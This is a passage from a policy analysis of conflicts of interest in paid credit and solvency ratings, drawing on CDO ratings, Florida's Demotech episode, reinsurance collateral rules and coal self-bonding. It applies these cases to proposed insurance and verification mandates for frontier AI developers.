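*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) provides the most detailed look inside an agency. It uses one major agency's data on 916 collateralised debt obligations issued between 1997 and 2007 to compare the share of each deal that the agency rated AAA with the share its own model would have rated AAA. The agency had adjusted the model's result upwards in 84% of cases, and the AAA portions were on average 12.1% larger than the model implied.

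The agency made the largest upward adjustments to the deals with the worst model results. In the bottom fifth, the model supported an AAA rating for 42.6% of the deal, and the agency's adjustments raised this to 69.4%. In the top fifth, the adjustment was close to zero. Deals with larger adjustments later suffered more downgrades, which is evidence against the explanation that analysts were using good judgment about information missing from the model. Griffin and Tang also found that only 1.4% of the AAA deals closed before April 2007 met the agency's published default standard for AAA, and that most met only its standard for AA.

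Who pays the rater matters for AI insurers because a rating committee might have to override AM Best's capital model to catch a policy that exposes an insurer to a rare catastrophe. The same freedom would let the committee be lenient to a valuable client, and an outsider who saw only the final rating could not tell whether the committee had been cautious or lenient.

Asking for a second rating might not help. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* reports that AAA claims rated by both Moody's and S&P were more likely to default than those rated by only one of them. The two agencies often disagreed considerably about a deal's risks but typically arrived at AAA portions of the same size.

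#### Loans that cost more after a downgrade

Agencies have often said that they made mistakes only on complicated securities. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, tested this claim on ordinary company loans whose interest rate rises if the borrower's rating falls. In 2005, for example, Disney arranged a $2.25 billion credit line. A downgrade from A+ to A would have cost it nothing, but a further downgrade to A- would have cost up to about $225,000 a year. If raters care about their clients' costs, they should be more reluctant to make the second downgrade than the first.

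Agencies were less likely to downgrade a company when a downgrade would raise its interest costs more. A one-standard-deviation increase in the cost of a downgrade was associated with a 26% lower chance of a downgrade, and the downgrades that did happen came more slowly. The effect was stronger when the agency's own rating determined the interest rate, and stronger still for potentially more profitable clients. It persisted in comparisons of the same loan at different times, so it is unlikely to have arisen because better companies chose contracts that tied interest to ratings. It also appeared after a sharp fall in commodity prices, when the affected companies had little room to hide their troubles.

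The median cost of a downgrade in this study was $520,000 a year. Under Trout's proposed mandate, an insurer that fell from A to A- could no longer cover a developer. If it had been charging 6% a year for a $5 billion policy, it would lose $300 million in yearly premiums, nearly 600 times the study's median. The study's results can't safely be extrapolated that far, and none of these studies examined AM Best's ratings of insurers, but the insurer would have a large incentive to avoid a downgrade.

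### The dispute over AI verifiers

Legislators already face a version of this problem over AI safety. Several recent bills rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies that would assess developers' safety practices under a government licence. These organisations would not rate solvency, but an insurer might base its premium on a verifier's report, and a solvency rater might then rely on the insurer's figures. A lenient verifier could therefore mislead both the insurer and the rater.

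In most of the schemes, the developer chooses and pays the verifier. The main federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would apply this requirement to developers that had earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on development over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed verifier "of its choice", according to the Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill. The verifier would continually assess whether the developer's safeguards kept catastrophic risk to an acceptable level (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). OpenAI has endorsed the bill's independent audits (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

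| Measure | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Requires the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier | Introduced on July 23, 2026; not law |
| SB 813 (California) | Would have given developers a shield from tort liability if they met a private body's standards | Failed in the 2026 session |
| Verification pilot (Connecticut) | Lets the state approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help developers in court without fully protecting them | Enacted in 2026 |

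The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Connecticut's pilot is voluntary, according to Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for verifiers. The law that contains it takes effect in stages between October 2026 and January 2028 (Mondaq, *Connecticut Enacts AI Framework While Colorado Scales Back Landmark AI Law*). A bill in the New York State Senate would also require large developers to hire a verifier every year, and would bar them from using their own affiliates.

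Supporters argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than a government agency could and can update their standards faster. They rely on licensing and competition to guard against leniency. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Department of Commerce would set standards for competence and independence and license only verifiers that met them. Fathom praises the bill for creating a competitive marketplace.

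Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, thinks competition will have the opposite effect. Developers can shop for a lenient verifier, just as issuers shopped for ratings, and verifiers that depend on repeat business have a reason to be lenient. Weil also doubts that licensing can solve this. To notice that a verifier is too lenient, a public body needs enough expertise to second-guess its technical judgments, and a government with that expertise would have less reason to use private verifiers.

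The second point goes a little too far. A public body that re-examined one assessment in ten would need far fewer people than one that did all the assessments itself, but it would still need expertise and money. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* supports mandatory vetting, with private verifiers as one way to do it, but argues that the $15 million budget of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation is too small for systematic assessment of models. It says that private vetting would depend on a properly funded centre just as much as government vetting would.

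Leniency may be hard to spot even with enough money. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes how hard it is to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. If competent verifiers can honestly disagree about a model, a biased verifier's leniency can pass for honest disagreement.

### Putting an insurer's capital at risk

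Like Trout, Weil would require developers to buy liability insurance and have insurers act as private regulators, so insurers would do the verifier's job. An insurer that was too lenient would have to pay the resulting claims. It could still hire outside specialists, but they would work for a company that loses money if they are wrong.

Both sides cite the safety certifier Underwriters Laboratories as a precedent. Supporters of verifiers cite it as a private certifier that people trust even though manufacturers pay for its tests. Weil replies that fire insurers backed its founding in 1894 because they needed honest assessments of electrical equipment, and that it earned its authority while it answered to them. Manufacturers can safely pay for the tests now because a faulty product would usually hurt their own customers, who therefore want a strict certifier. An AI developer's customers may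 have less reason to want one, because a cyberattack by its model may hurt people who never dealt with the developer.

This is an improvement for losses that insurers can afford. It works less well for catastrophes, as Weil concedes. Extreme losses would exceed the insurer's capital and leave it judgment-proof too, so it would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. A $5 billion policy with a 0.3% yearly chance of a claim has an average claim of $15 million a year. The insurer with $2 billion of capital can lose only that $2 billion, or $6 million a year on average. The other $9 million falls on victims, and the insurer has no financial reason to count it.

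A lenient insurer could also prosper for a long time. Like Reliance, it might sell cover too cheaply and keep a good rating. Without yearly claims to reveal the mistake, it could win most of the market.

Weil answers that insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones, that public oversight would continue for extreme risks, and that all frontier developers might share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them caused. Weil also argues that the precautions that prevent smaller losses, such as tighter security and closer monitoring, are largely the same ones that prevent catastrophes. This is plausible for a model that escapes its test environment, but less obvious for one that helps someone make a pathogen, since insurers may not have a series of small pathogen claims to learn from.

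The proposal also makes the solvency rater more important. Weil describes the government's remaining tasks as fairly simple: setting the minimum cover and checking that insurers follow the usual solvency and conduct rules. But the insurer's incentive to be careful depends on having enough capital to lose. If the government left the solvency check to a rater the insurer paid, the original conflict of interest would return, now at the insurer rather than the developer.

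### Which remedies would make honesty pay?

The table uses the earlier example to show how each proposed remedy would change the rater's calculation. It assumes that the insurer buys another $3 million a year of consulting from its rater, so leniency protects $8 million a year in total. For peer review, it also assumes a 5% chance each year that independent experts re-examine the rating, and a 50% chance that they recognise leniency if they do.

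| Remedy | What leniency protects each year | Its expected yearly cost | Does leniency pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $8 million | $2.5 million | Yes |
| Ban on consulting | $5 million | $2.5 million | Yes |
| Ban on consulting, and a third party assigns the rater | Almost nothing | $2.5 million | No |
| Ban on consulting, and peer review that ruins a lenient rater | $5 million | $15 million | No |
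| Ban on consulting, and peer review that costs a lenient rater $50 million | $5 million | $3.75 million | Yes |

A ban on consulting is cheap and sensible, but the rating fee alone is enough to make leniency pay.

Assigning raters to insurers would change the raters' incentives most. A public body could keep a list of approved raters and assign one to each insurer, in rotation or by lot, so that a rater's strictness would not affect how much business it got. Mathis and colleagues propose a related arrangement called "platform-pays". But frequent rotation would interrupt the dialogue between a rater and an insurer, and a rater that gets its share of the work regardless of quality has less reason to do it well. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that shopping has inflated ratings but argues that removing the incentive to inflate would not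 make them accurate.

A milder reform would let the insurer choose its rater but require it to pay before learning the rating. In 2008 the New York attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement of this kind with the three largest rating agencies. In the model by Bolton and colleagues, payment in advance removes the rater's reason to inflate ratings but does not stop issuers from shopping for them, because an issuer can still pay for several and publish the best. Bolton and colleagues would therefore require agencies to disclose every rating an issuer requests. AI insurers would need the same rule, since AM Best can issue ratings privately. Bolton and colleagues warn that fixed fees might also weaken a rater's reason to invest in better models, so somebody would have to oversee its methods.

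Peer review works by finding lenient ratings before a catastrophe reveals them. Its effect depends on the penalty, as the table shows, and reviewers might hesitate to impose one that would ruin a rater over a disputed judgment. They would have firmer grounds for a penalty if the rater had broken its own published method than if it had estimated the risk of a claim at 0.3% and their own estimate was 0.5%.

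Raters paid by the people who use ratings can still face conflicts of interest, because an investor who already owns a bond may not want it downgraded. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which the client's position biased participants' ratings, although the bias was weaker when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. Victims of an AI catastrophe could not pay in any case, since nobody knows in advance who they will be.

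A regulator could hire the rater and charge the cost to all developers or insurers. A $5 million fee would be small, about 0.4% of the lowest likely premium on a $20 billion policy. Letting a pool controlled by developers hire the rater would be worse, because all of them would prefer lenient ratings. A regulator might also sometimes want a lenient rating, for example if a strict one would force a popular AI service to close, but it would have no fee to lose.

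Legal liability for false ratings is the remaining remedy, and its record is discouraging. S&P and Moody's both reached large settlements with the US government over their ratings of mortgage securities and renewed their commitment to accurate ratings. Herpfer and Maturana found no change afterwards in how the agencies rated loan borrowers. The agencies were as reluctant as before to make downgrades that would cost their clients money.

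For a rater of AI insurers, even unlimited liability might achieve little. In the example, exposure of the rater's leniency already destroys its $500 million franchise. If the rater has no other assets, it would be as judgment-proof as the developer. A court could order it to pay $20 billion but could collect nothing more, so the expected cost of leniency would still be $2.5 million a year. Holding back ten years of the rater's fees would put another $50 million at risk but add only $250,000 a year to that expected cost.

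Victims would also have to prove that the rating was false when the rater issued it. The insurer's failure alone would not prove this, because even an insurer correctly judged to have a 0.3% yearly chance of failing will sometimes fail. Evidence like Griffin and Tang's would be more useful in court, because it compares an agency's ratings with the agency's own model and published standards. A law could require raters to publish their standards and record every adjustment and the reasons for it, which would help peer reviewers as well as judges.

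## What happens when a public rule depends on a private rating?

When no law requires a rating, an insurer pays for one because customers want to know whether it can meet its claims, and they will lose interest in a rater that is often wrong. A legal requirement makes the rating valuable for another reason, because the insurer can't sell its product without it. Partnoy (1999), in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets*, called this permission to sell a "regulatory license" and argued that rating agencies profited more from selling it than from the information in their ratings.

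Suppose two insurers are equally sound, but AM Best rates one A and the other A-. Either could profitably provide a developer's $20 billion guarantee for $1.2 billion a year. If the law accepts only the insurer rated A, that insurer can charge $1.3 billion. The developer then pays an extra $100 million a year, but victims are no better protected. The insurer would be willing to pay its rater part of that $100 million for the A, whether or not the rating is accurate.

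The licence also reduces how much the rater would lose if it were exposed. The lenient rater in the earlier example expected to lose $2.5 million a year through exposure, assuming all its customers would leave. If the law still accepted its ratings, insurers would still need them, and the rater might keep 60% of its business. Its expected loss would then fall to $1 million a year, compared with a fee of $5 million.

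Partnoy later told the SEC, the federal regulator of credit rating agencies, that the agencies' errors and conflicts of interest were symptoms and dependence on ratings was the disease. The economist Lawrence White made a similar case to the Senate Banking Committee in 2009. He said that regulators had given the agencies' opinions "the force of law", and that the SEC had made things worse in 1975 by creating an official category of recognised agencies, which kept competitors out. Only three agencies were in that category at the end of 2000.

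AM Best's grades separate strong insurers from weak ones, so the argument goes too far if it means that ratings contain no information. But a rating can be informative and still be worth more as a permit than as information, and a rater whose grades were nearly uninformative might stay in business by selling permits. American home insurance comes close to a test of whether that can happen.

### How much collateral a better rating saves

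State rules on reinsurance are the closest working model for an AI assurance rule. An insurer that passes risk to a reinsurer wants to count the reinsurer's promise in its accounts. State regulators used to let insurers count the promises of many foreign reinsurers in full only if the reinsurer posted collateral for everything it owed. In 2011 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators write model rules, reduced the collateral for foreign reinsurers that a state has certified. The table applies the collateral scale in NAIC's *Credit for Reinsurance Model Regulation* (2019) to a $20 billion obligation.

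| Level | AM Best | S&P and Fitch | Moody's | Collateral | On $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure-1 | A++ | AAA | Aaa | 0% | $0 |
| Secure-2 | A+ | AA+ to AA- | Aa1 to Aa3 | 10% | $2 billion |
| Secure-3 | A | A+, A | A1, A2 | 20% | $4 billion |
| Secure-4 | A- | A- | A3 | 50% | $10 billion |
| Secure-5 | B++, B+ | BBB+ to BBB- | Baa1 to Baa3 | 75% | $15 billion |
| Vulnerable-6 | B or below | BB+ or below | Ba1 or below | 100% | $20 billion |

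If the reinsurer fell from A to A-, as the invented insurer Waystar did, it would have to post another $6 billion in collateral. An upgrade lowers the requirement only for new contracts, but a downgrade raises it for all the business the reinsurer has taken on as a certified reinsurer. It would have to find the money just as its finances were getting worse, much as AIG did after its downgrade.

The model regulation lets a certified reinsurer wait a year after a natural catastrophe before posting collateral for the claims, provided it keeps paying on time. The deferral covers fire, homeowners', earthquake and other mainly property insurance. It does not cover ordinary liability insurance, so an AI developer's guarantor would probably not qualify.

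The steps do not follow risk very closely either. In Fitch's figures, corporate bonds defaulted at a rate of 0.02% a year at AAA and 0.75% at BBB-, the lowest investment grade. If reinsurers failed at the same rates and paid nothing beyond their collateral, the $20 billion that an AAA reinsurer owes without collateral would have an expected loss of $4 million a year. A BBB- reinsurer would owe only $5 billion without collateral, but the expected loss on that would be $37.5 million a year.

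Still, the scale has safeguards that a simple A requirement lacks. A reinsurer needs ratings from at least two agencies, and the lowest one counts. In the earlier example of rating shopping, a law that accepted an A from any of four agencies would let an undeserving insurer through 34% of the time. If the insurer had to pick two agencies in advance and the lower rating counted, it would get through 1% of the time. If it could try all four and hide the two worst results, it would get through about 5% of the time.

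The private rating also sets only the best level a state may assign. The commissioner can choose a worse level after reviewing the reinsurer's audited accounts, its regulatory record and its reputation for paying promptly. If the reinsurer has more than $50 million in undisputed payments over 90 days late, the commissioner must raise its collateral by at least one level. This requirement catches reinsurers that can pay but don't, a problem that a solvency rating might miss.

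States still use the scale, as the Illinois Department of Insurance's *Certified Reinsurer List for Year End 2026* (2026) shows. But NAIC has added another route that needs no private rating, mainly for reinsurers from the European Union and Britain. They can avoid collateral if they have at least $250 million of capital, meet a solvency ratio and pay claims promptly. Their home supervisor must confirm the capital and the ratio every year. The European ratio compares an insurer's capital with its losses in a 1-in-200 year. That test could miss an AI policy with a 0.3% yearly chance of a claim, as AM Best's does, because the claim is rarer than the losses the test covers. Replacing the private rater with a public supervisor would therefore not be enough to solve the problem.

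### A rater for insurers that others would not rate

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee them. They require each home's insurer to have a minimum rating, and the insurer pays to be rated. They accept ratings from AM Best, S&P, KBRA and Demotech, and set a separate minimum for each agency. The minimum rating from Demotech is A.

Demotech came to Florida because of this rule. After Hurricane Andrew in 1992, the state created a public insurer for homeowners who could not find private cover, and by 1996 it wanted to move those policies to private companies. The new companies needed a rating that Fannie and Freddie would accept. According to a letter from Demotech (2022) to Florida's insurance commissioner, the older agencies were unwilling or unable to rate them, so the state asked Demotech to consider doing it. By 2022 Demotech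 rated companies with about 60% of the market.

Sastry, Sen and Tenekedjieva (2024), in *When Insurers Exit*, examined what happened to these companies. They combined county-level records of the policies that Florida's insurers sold from 2009 to 2018 with the insurers' accounts and rating histories, and with data on mortgages.

| | Insurers with a Demotech rating | Insurers rated only by AM Best or S&P |
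|---|---|---|
| Average assets | $300 million | Over $3 billion |
| Average number of states | 3 | 27 |
| Premiums from home insurance | 70% | 25% |
| Premiums passed to reinsurers | Close to 50% | Under 15% |
| Entered insolvency proceedings, 2009–2022 | 19% | None |

According to a letter from three senators that the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2025) published, 99.7% of Demotech's ratings were A or better. If the same share of insurers had at least an A, a lender could learn almost nothing from the rating. Across the whole group, 19% of insurers failed in 14 years. Even if every insurer without an A had failed, the failure rate among the rest would have been 18.8%. At a steady pace, 19% in 14 years is about 14% in ten, while Demotech's own estimates put the ten-year failure rate for these grades at between 2% and 10%.

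Sastry and colleagues tested whether AM Best would have been stricter by building a regression that predicts its ratings from an insurer's size, diversification, debt, capital, investments and reinsurance. The regression explained close to 60% of the variation in AM Best's actual ratings. They then applied it to Demotech's insurers, using the last year in which each had at least an A. About 67% would have missed Freddie Mac's minimum and 21% Fannie Mae's. The prediction is rough for any single company, since most insurers that AM Best rated were much larger. The actual failures are better evidence because they do not depend on the model.

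One of the failed companies, Magnolia, began selling in Florida in April 2008 with an A rating from Demotech, and by the end of the year it had taken over more than 100,000 policies from the state insurer. It expected claims to use up 25% of its premiums, but they used up 47%. It went into liquidation in April 2010. Like Magnolia, a mutual insurer founded by AI developers would need its rating before it had any record of claims.

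Lenders seem to have known that some of these insurers were weak. They can sell a mortgage to Fannie or Freddie only if it is below a certain size, and must bear the risk of larger ones, called jumbo loans. In counties where Hurricane Irma had exposed many homeowners to failing insurers, lenders rejected about two percentage points more jumbo applications but became no stricter about loans they could sell. The researchers estimate that this lack of screening led to over 8,000 extra loans a year, worth close to $2 billion. When a lender meant to sell a loan, the insurer's rating mattered mainly because it permitted the sale, as Partnoy's argument would predict.

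In Insurance Journal's *Demotech's Petrelli Responds to WSJ Article. Others Say it Echoes Old Concerns* (2025), Demotech's president, Joseph Petrelli, called the study incomplete, out of date and part of a "hit job". He blamed the insurers' failures on law firms that used online advertising to turn ordinary claims into lawsuits. The failed companies had about 3% of the market, but their share of new litigated claims rose to nearly 20% over three years, and Petrelli said that no actuary or auditor had noticed the rise.

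Litigation was a real burden on Florida's insurers. In the figures Demotech sent to the state, Florida had 7% of the country's homeowners' claims and 75% of the lawsuits over them. But industry veterans told Insurance Journal that the state's market was showing signs of strain as early as 2016, and that many people had noticed. The strain was also visible in some insurers' accounts. Southern Fidelity's yearly loss grew from about $5.2 million in 2017 to $122 million in 2021, and its surplus shrank from $136 million to $42 million. Demotech kept rating it favourably during those years, then withdrew the rating in mid-2022, two weeks before the company became insolvent. A rater of one-state insurers should also look for risks that can hit many of them at once, such as a surge of lawsuits.

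Demotech's better defence is that without its ratings, many Floridians could not have bought insurance that mortgage lenders accept, or a home. This is a good reason to let small insurers operate, but it doesn't justify giving them an A rating.

### Florida's response to a threatened downgrade

In July 2022 Demotech tried to be stricter. On July 19 it warned at least 17 insurers that it would lower their ratings from A to "substantial" or "moderate" within a week, according to Florida Politics' *Florida regulators to use Citizens as backstop to struggling insurance market*. The downgrades would have forced mortgage lenders to move their customers to other insurers in the middle of hurricane season.

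Florida's chief financial officer called Demotech a "rogue ratings agency", and the state's insurance commissioner, David Altmaier, accused it of applying its method inconsistently and holding the market "hostage". Demotech postponed the announcement it had planned for July 26.

The next day, the state announced a way around the rating. Fannie and Freddie make an exception to their rating requirement if a reinsurer promises to pay every covered claim that an insolvent insurer can't. *Florida Establishes Temporary Reinsurance Arrangement for Insurers Facing Potential Financial Stability Rating* (Bequer, 2022) explained that Citizens, the state's public insurer of last resort, would make that promise for insurers that Demotech downgraded. The Florida Office of Insurance Regulation's *Florida's Temporary Market Stabilization Arrangement* calls the arrangement "a substitute for an acceptable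 financial stability rating" and lists one participant, United Property & Casualty.

Demotech eventually downgraded one insurer and withdrew its ratings of two others. The three senators took this as a sign that political pressure had influenced Demotech more than analysis had. The timing is consistent with that view, but Demotech was also hearing appeals from the insurers and considering new information, so some may have deserved to avoid a downgrade.

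Altmaier's office had understandable reasons to shield the insurers. A downgrade would have disrupted homeowners' cover at once, while the insurers might never have failed. Many of the displaced homeowners would have turned to Citizens, whose losses fall on the state's insurance customers and taxpayers, and the office said the arrangement would help to keep them out. A downgrade can also cause the failure of an insurer that might have recovered, as Reliance's case suggests. But the office already had information about weak insurers, and Demotech pointed out that the office itself had referred insurers for extra monitoring for comparable reasons. A rating requirement intended to keep weak insurers out had therefore led the public to guarantee one.

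The state then looked for alternatives to Demotech, including a review organisation of its own, but nothing changed. The legislature's consultants concluded in 2023 that Demotech did not appear to follow some practices common at other agencies, such as standard conflict-of-interest policies. In the year after the dispute, only three of Florida's 50 largest insurers left Demotech for KBRA, and three others added a KBRA rating. The American Prospect's *New Reforms, Same Old Florida Home Insurance Market* (2025) reported that one newer insurer, Slide, had an A from Demotech and a C- from Weiss, another rating firm.

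In December 2025, Senators Sheldon Whitehouse, Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren sent Demotech 24 questions. They asked how it earned its money, whether it had checked past ratings against later failures, and what had happened to the insurers it had planned to downgrade. They also cited a Wall Street Journal finding that one in ten of the insurers Demotech rated A at the end of 2014 had defaulted by the end of 2024. As members of the minority party, they could not compel answers. By then Demotech was rating insurers that collected a third of home insurance premiums in Louisiana and nearly a quarter in Texas. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Does Your Insurance Protect You from Climate Risk?*, Sastry called on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to screen insurers better.

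### Replacing ratings with a model

Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 told federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules and substitute their own standards of creditworthiness. White had recommended something similar the year before. *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* (Partnoy 2017) concluded that Dodd-Frank's rating reforms had failed because regulators resisted them. Ratings are convenient for regulators, who must otherwise do the analysis or find somebody else to do it. Section 939A binds only federal agencies, so states can keep the reinsurance scale and could put ratings into an AI law.

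State insurance regulators had already tried a replacement for ratings. Life insurers held $145 billion of residential mortgage securities without government backing, and asked for relief when downgrades raised the capital they had to hold, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Life Insurance Firms Seek Relief as Slumping Non-Agency MBS Push Capital Requirements*. In 2009 the regulators' association, the NAIC, stopped using ratings for these securities and hired the investment manager PIMCO to estimate the expected loss on each. BlackRock later did the same for commercial mortgage securities. Because regulators chose the modellers, issuers could no longer shop for a lenient opinion.

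The reform also changed the capital formula. According to *Rethinking the Use of Credit Ratings in Capital Regulations* (Hanley and Nikolova, 2013), regulators began to consider how much an insurer could still lose. This was sensible in principle, since an insurer that values a bond at $50 in its accounts has less to lose than one that values it at $100.

But the formula covered only expected losses. Suppose an insurer has written a $100 bond down to $70, and the model predicts that the bond will pay $70 on average. The insurer expects no further loss, so the rule treats the bond as almost riskless. If the bond is equally likely to pay $90 or $50, the insurer has a 50% chance of losing another $20 and almost no capital set aside for that loss.

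Becker and Opp (2013), in *Regulatory reform and risk-taking*, calculated that by 2012 insurers had to hold $3.73 billion against mortgage securities, instead of $19.36 billion under the old system. Becker, Opp and Saidi (2020), in *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry*, estimated that the reform reduced capital requirements by over $18 billion at the time it was introduced. They found that insurers became less likely to sell poorly rated mortgage securities (40% of their high-yield assets by 2015). They attribute the change to the capital rule, based partly on a comparison of securities just above and below the new formula's cut-offs. Insurers short of capital were especially likely to keep downgraded securities.

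An expected-loss formula would be even less suitable for AI. A $20 billion guarantee with a 0.3% yearly chance of a claim has an expected loss of $60 million a year. A guarantor that held $60 million would satisfy the formula but could pay victims only 0.3% of what it owed them.

### Problems an AI assurance rule would inherit

Trout's proposed mandate would accept an A from AM Best and refuse an A-, so a rater would be especially reluctant to make that downgrade. Regulators of mines and offshore wells have used rating thresholds too. The scale for reinsurance collateral is more gradual, but its steps are still large. If posting collateral costs 5% of its value each year, avoiding the $6 billion increase from A to A- is worth $300 million a year to the reinsurer. If each step were $1 billion, a rating one notch too high would save the reinsurer $50 million a year.

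Another way to avoid a threshold is to charge for the risk. In written testimony to the Senate Budget Committee, Sen suggested that Fannie and Freddie include the risk of a fragile insurer in the fees they charge for guaranteeing mortgages. An AI regulator could likewise charge a developer a higher annual fee if its guarantor is weaker. The fee alone would not compensate victims, but the money could go into a reserve for them.

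Legislators would also face pressure to accept new raters. If AM Best refused to rate a developers' mutual, or gave it a B+, the developers might have no lawful way to insure. Officials who did not want to shut down the industry would then look for a rater willing to help, as Florida did in 1996. Naming the accepted agencies in the statute would keep lenient newcomers out but also create the protected group that White objected to. It might be better to admit new raters and set each one's minimum rating according to its record with ordinary insurers. Fannie and Freddie already set separate minimums, but the failures in Florida suggest that they set Demotech's too low. Even a well-chosen minimum would not show how well a rater judged AI risks.

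A regulator might not enforce the rule when a guarantor is downgraded. Suppose a developer's guarantor falls to A-, below the required rating, and the regulator puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe that leaves the whole $20 billion guarantee unpaid at 0.3%. Waiting a year would cost victims $60 million on average, while making the developer suspend its models until it finds another guarantor might cost its customers $1 billion. Waiting looks better each year, but over 15 years the chance that victims go unpaid reaches 4.4%. A developer that expects the regulator to wait also has little reason to pay for a stronger guarantor.

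A penalty that takes effect gradually would be easier to enforce. When a reinsurer loses its certification or its rating changes, the NAIC rules generally let insurers keep counting its promises for three months, unless the regulator finds a high risk that it won't pay. An AI law could give developers the same three months. That delay would cost victims $15 million on average in this example. The law could also require developers to arrange a replacement guarantor in advance, but with so few insurers willing to cover AI catastrophes, a developer might not find one.

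## Why did environmental guarantees fail when companies went bankrupt?

In 2015, American coal regulators had to decide whether to enforce an assurance rule against a company that probably could not afford to obey it. Since 1977, federal law has required coal companies to reclaim the land they mine, mostly by regrading and replanting it. They must also provide enough financial assurance for a regulator to finish the work if they don't. But states can accept a self-bond, which is only the company's own promise to pay.

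### How a company qualified to guarantee itself

The federal Office of Surface Mining Reclamation and Enforcement set the minimum conditions for self-bonds in its 1983 rule, *Bond and Insurance Requirements for Surface Coal Mining and Reclamation Operations*. A company needed at least five years of continuous operation and had to pass one of three tests.

| Test | What the company had to show |
|---|---|
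| Bond rating | A rating of A or higher |
| Net worth | Tangible net worth of at least $10 million, and two financial ratios |
| Fixed assets | At least $20 million of fixed assets in the United States, and the same two ratios |

The ratios limit total liabilities to 2.5 times net worth and require current assets of at least 1.2 times current liabilities. States that allow self-bonds write these tests into their own rules. For example, Illinois General Assembly's *Title 62* accepts an A rating from either Moody's or S&P on the company's latest bond issue. A company's self-bonds also cannot exceed 25% of its tangible net worth in the United States, according to GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018).

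Only the first test involves a rating agency. The other two use the company's accounts, which describe its past, so they can let a company do without a guarantor until it is too weak to attract one. Suppose a company has $3.5 billion of tangible assets, all in the United States, and $2.5 billion of liabilities. Its net worth is $1 billion, its liabilities are exactly 2.5 times that, and it can self-bond up to $250 million. If lower coal prices cut the value of its assets by 10%, its net worth falls to $650 million and its liabilities are 3.8 times that. It then fails the test and must find $250 million of bonds from sureties that can see the same accounts.

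GAO notes that OSMRE wanted rules that states could apply without employing financial experts. But by 2018, OSMRE officials thought regulators often needed such experts because large coal companies had become so complicated.

Under the same rules, a developer would need a tangible net worth of $80 billion to self-bond the illustrative $20 billion. Anthropic's $131 billion might be enough. Most of its roughly $800 billion of commitments to buy computing power would probably not count against it, because companies do not usually record such commitments as liabilities until the supplier delivers.

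### Three bankruptcies in nine months

Alpha Natural Resources filed for bankruptcy in August 2015, Arch Coal in January 2016 and Peabody Energy in April 2016. They were three of the largest US coal companies and had about $2 billion of self-bonds between them. Cheap natural gas had taken much of their business with power stations. All three had also borrowed heavily in 2011 to buy producers of steelmaking coal, shortly before the price of that coal collapsed. A state that held self-bonds from several coal companies was less protected than it seemed, because one fall in prices could weaken all of them.

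The credit rating agencies were not to blame for this. They had rated all three companies' debt below investment grade well before the bankruptcies, so the companies almost certainly qualified for self-bonding through the accounting tests. If the rules had required an A rating, none of the three could have self-bonded in the years before they failed. This is a point in favour of ratings, but hardly any coal company has an A, so the requirement would have come close to banning self-bonding.

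The accounting tests also applied only to whichever company in a group asked to self-bond. A subsidiary with good mines and little debt could pass while its parent was in financial trouble. GAO found that the subsidiary did not have to submit information about its parent's finances, although the parent might draw on the subsidiary's assets to pay its own debts. Even a regulator that knew about the parent's problems would have struggled to refuse the subsidiary's request. In March 2016 the environmental group WildEarth Guardians petitioned OSMRE to stop companies with a history of insolvency, and their subsidiaries, from self-bonding.

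#### Why Wyoming did not insist

Wyoming, the largest coal-producing state, had tried some years earlier to make its self-bonding rules more flexible without increasing the risk to the state. OSMRE (2009) approved only part of the plan.

In 2015 Wyoming's regulator decided that one operator no longer qualified to self-bond and ordered it to replace its $411 million bond. GAO does not name the operator, but the sum and dates match Alpha. The company entered bankruptcy without replacing the bond. Wyoming then agreed to suspend enforcement until the company had reorganised its debts, and let it keep mining with no valid assurance. In return, the state got a claim to $61 million, about 15% of the estimated clean-up cost, which would rank ahead of most other creditors' claims if the company were liquidated.

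Wyoming had a reason to wait before demanding a new bond. Suppose that demanding one would have closed the mines and left the state with the whole $411 million bill. Suppose also that if the state waited, there was an 80% chance that the company would recover and replace the bond. If the company did not recover, the state would collect $61 million and be $350 million short. Most regulators would wait, because waiting would cost the state $70 million on average, while enforcing the rule would cost it $411 million.

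A smaller case in Utah shows the same problem. A mine operator stopped mining in 2012 and filed for bankruptcy in 2013. In 2014 the state recalculated the cost of reclaiming the mine and asked the operator to add about $195,000 to its existing $445,000 assurance, which it never did. The state expected the original assurance to be enough, so this time the delay probably did no harm.

OSMRE asked Wyoming, Illinois, Indiana and New Mexico to explain how the three bankrupt companies could still comply with the self-bonding rules. In August 2016 it advised states not to accept new self-bonds until the coal market had stabilised, which it did not expect before 2021. It withdrew that advice after the administration changed.

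#### Money at risk and money lost

The $2 billion was the amount at risk, not a loss to taxpayers. Alpha replaced its self-bonds about 17 months after Wyoming ordered it to. By October 2017, all three companies had completed their bankruptcy plans and either had replaced their self-bonds or were expected to. GAO reports no case in which the public had to pay for one of their self-bonded mines. States still held $1.2 billion of self-bonds in 2017, including $426 million in Wyoming.

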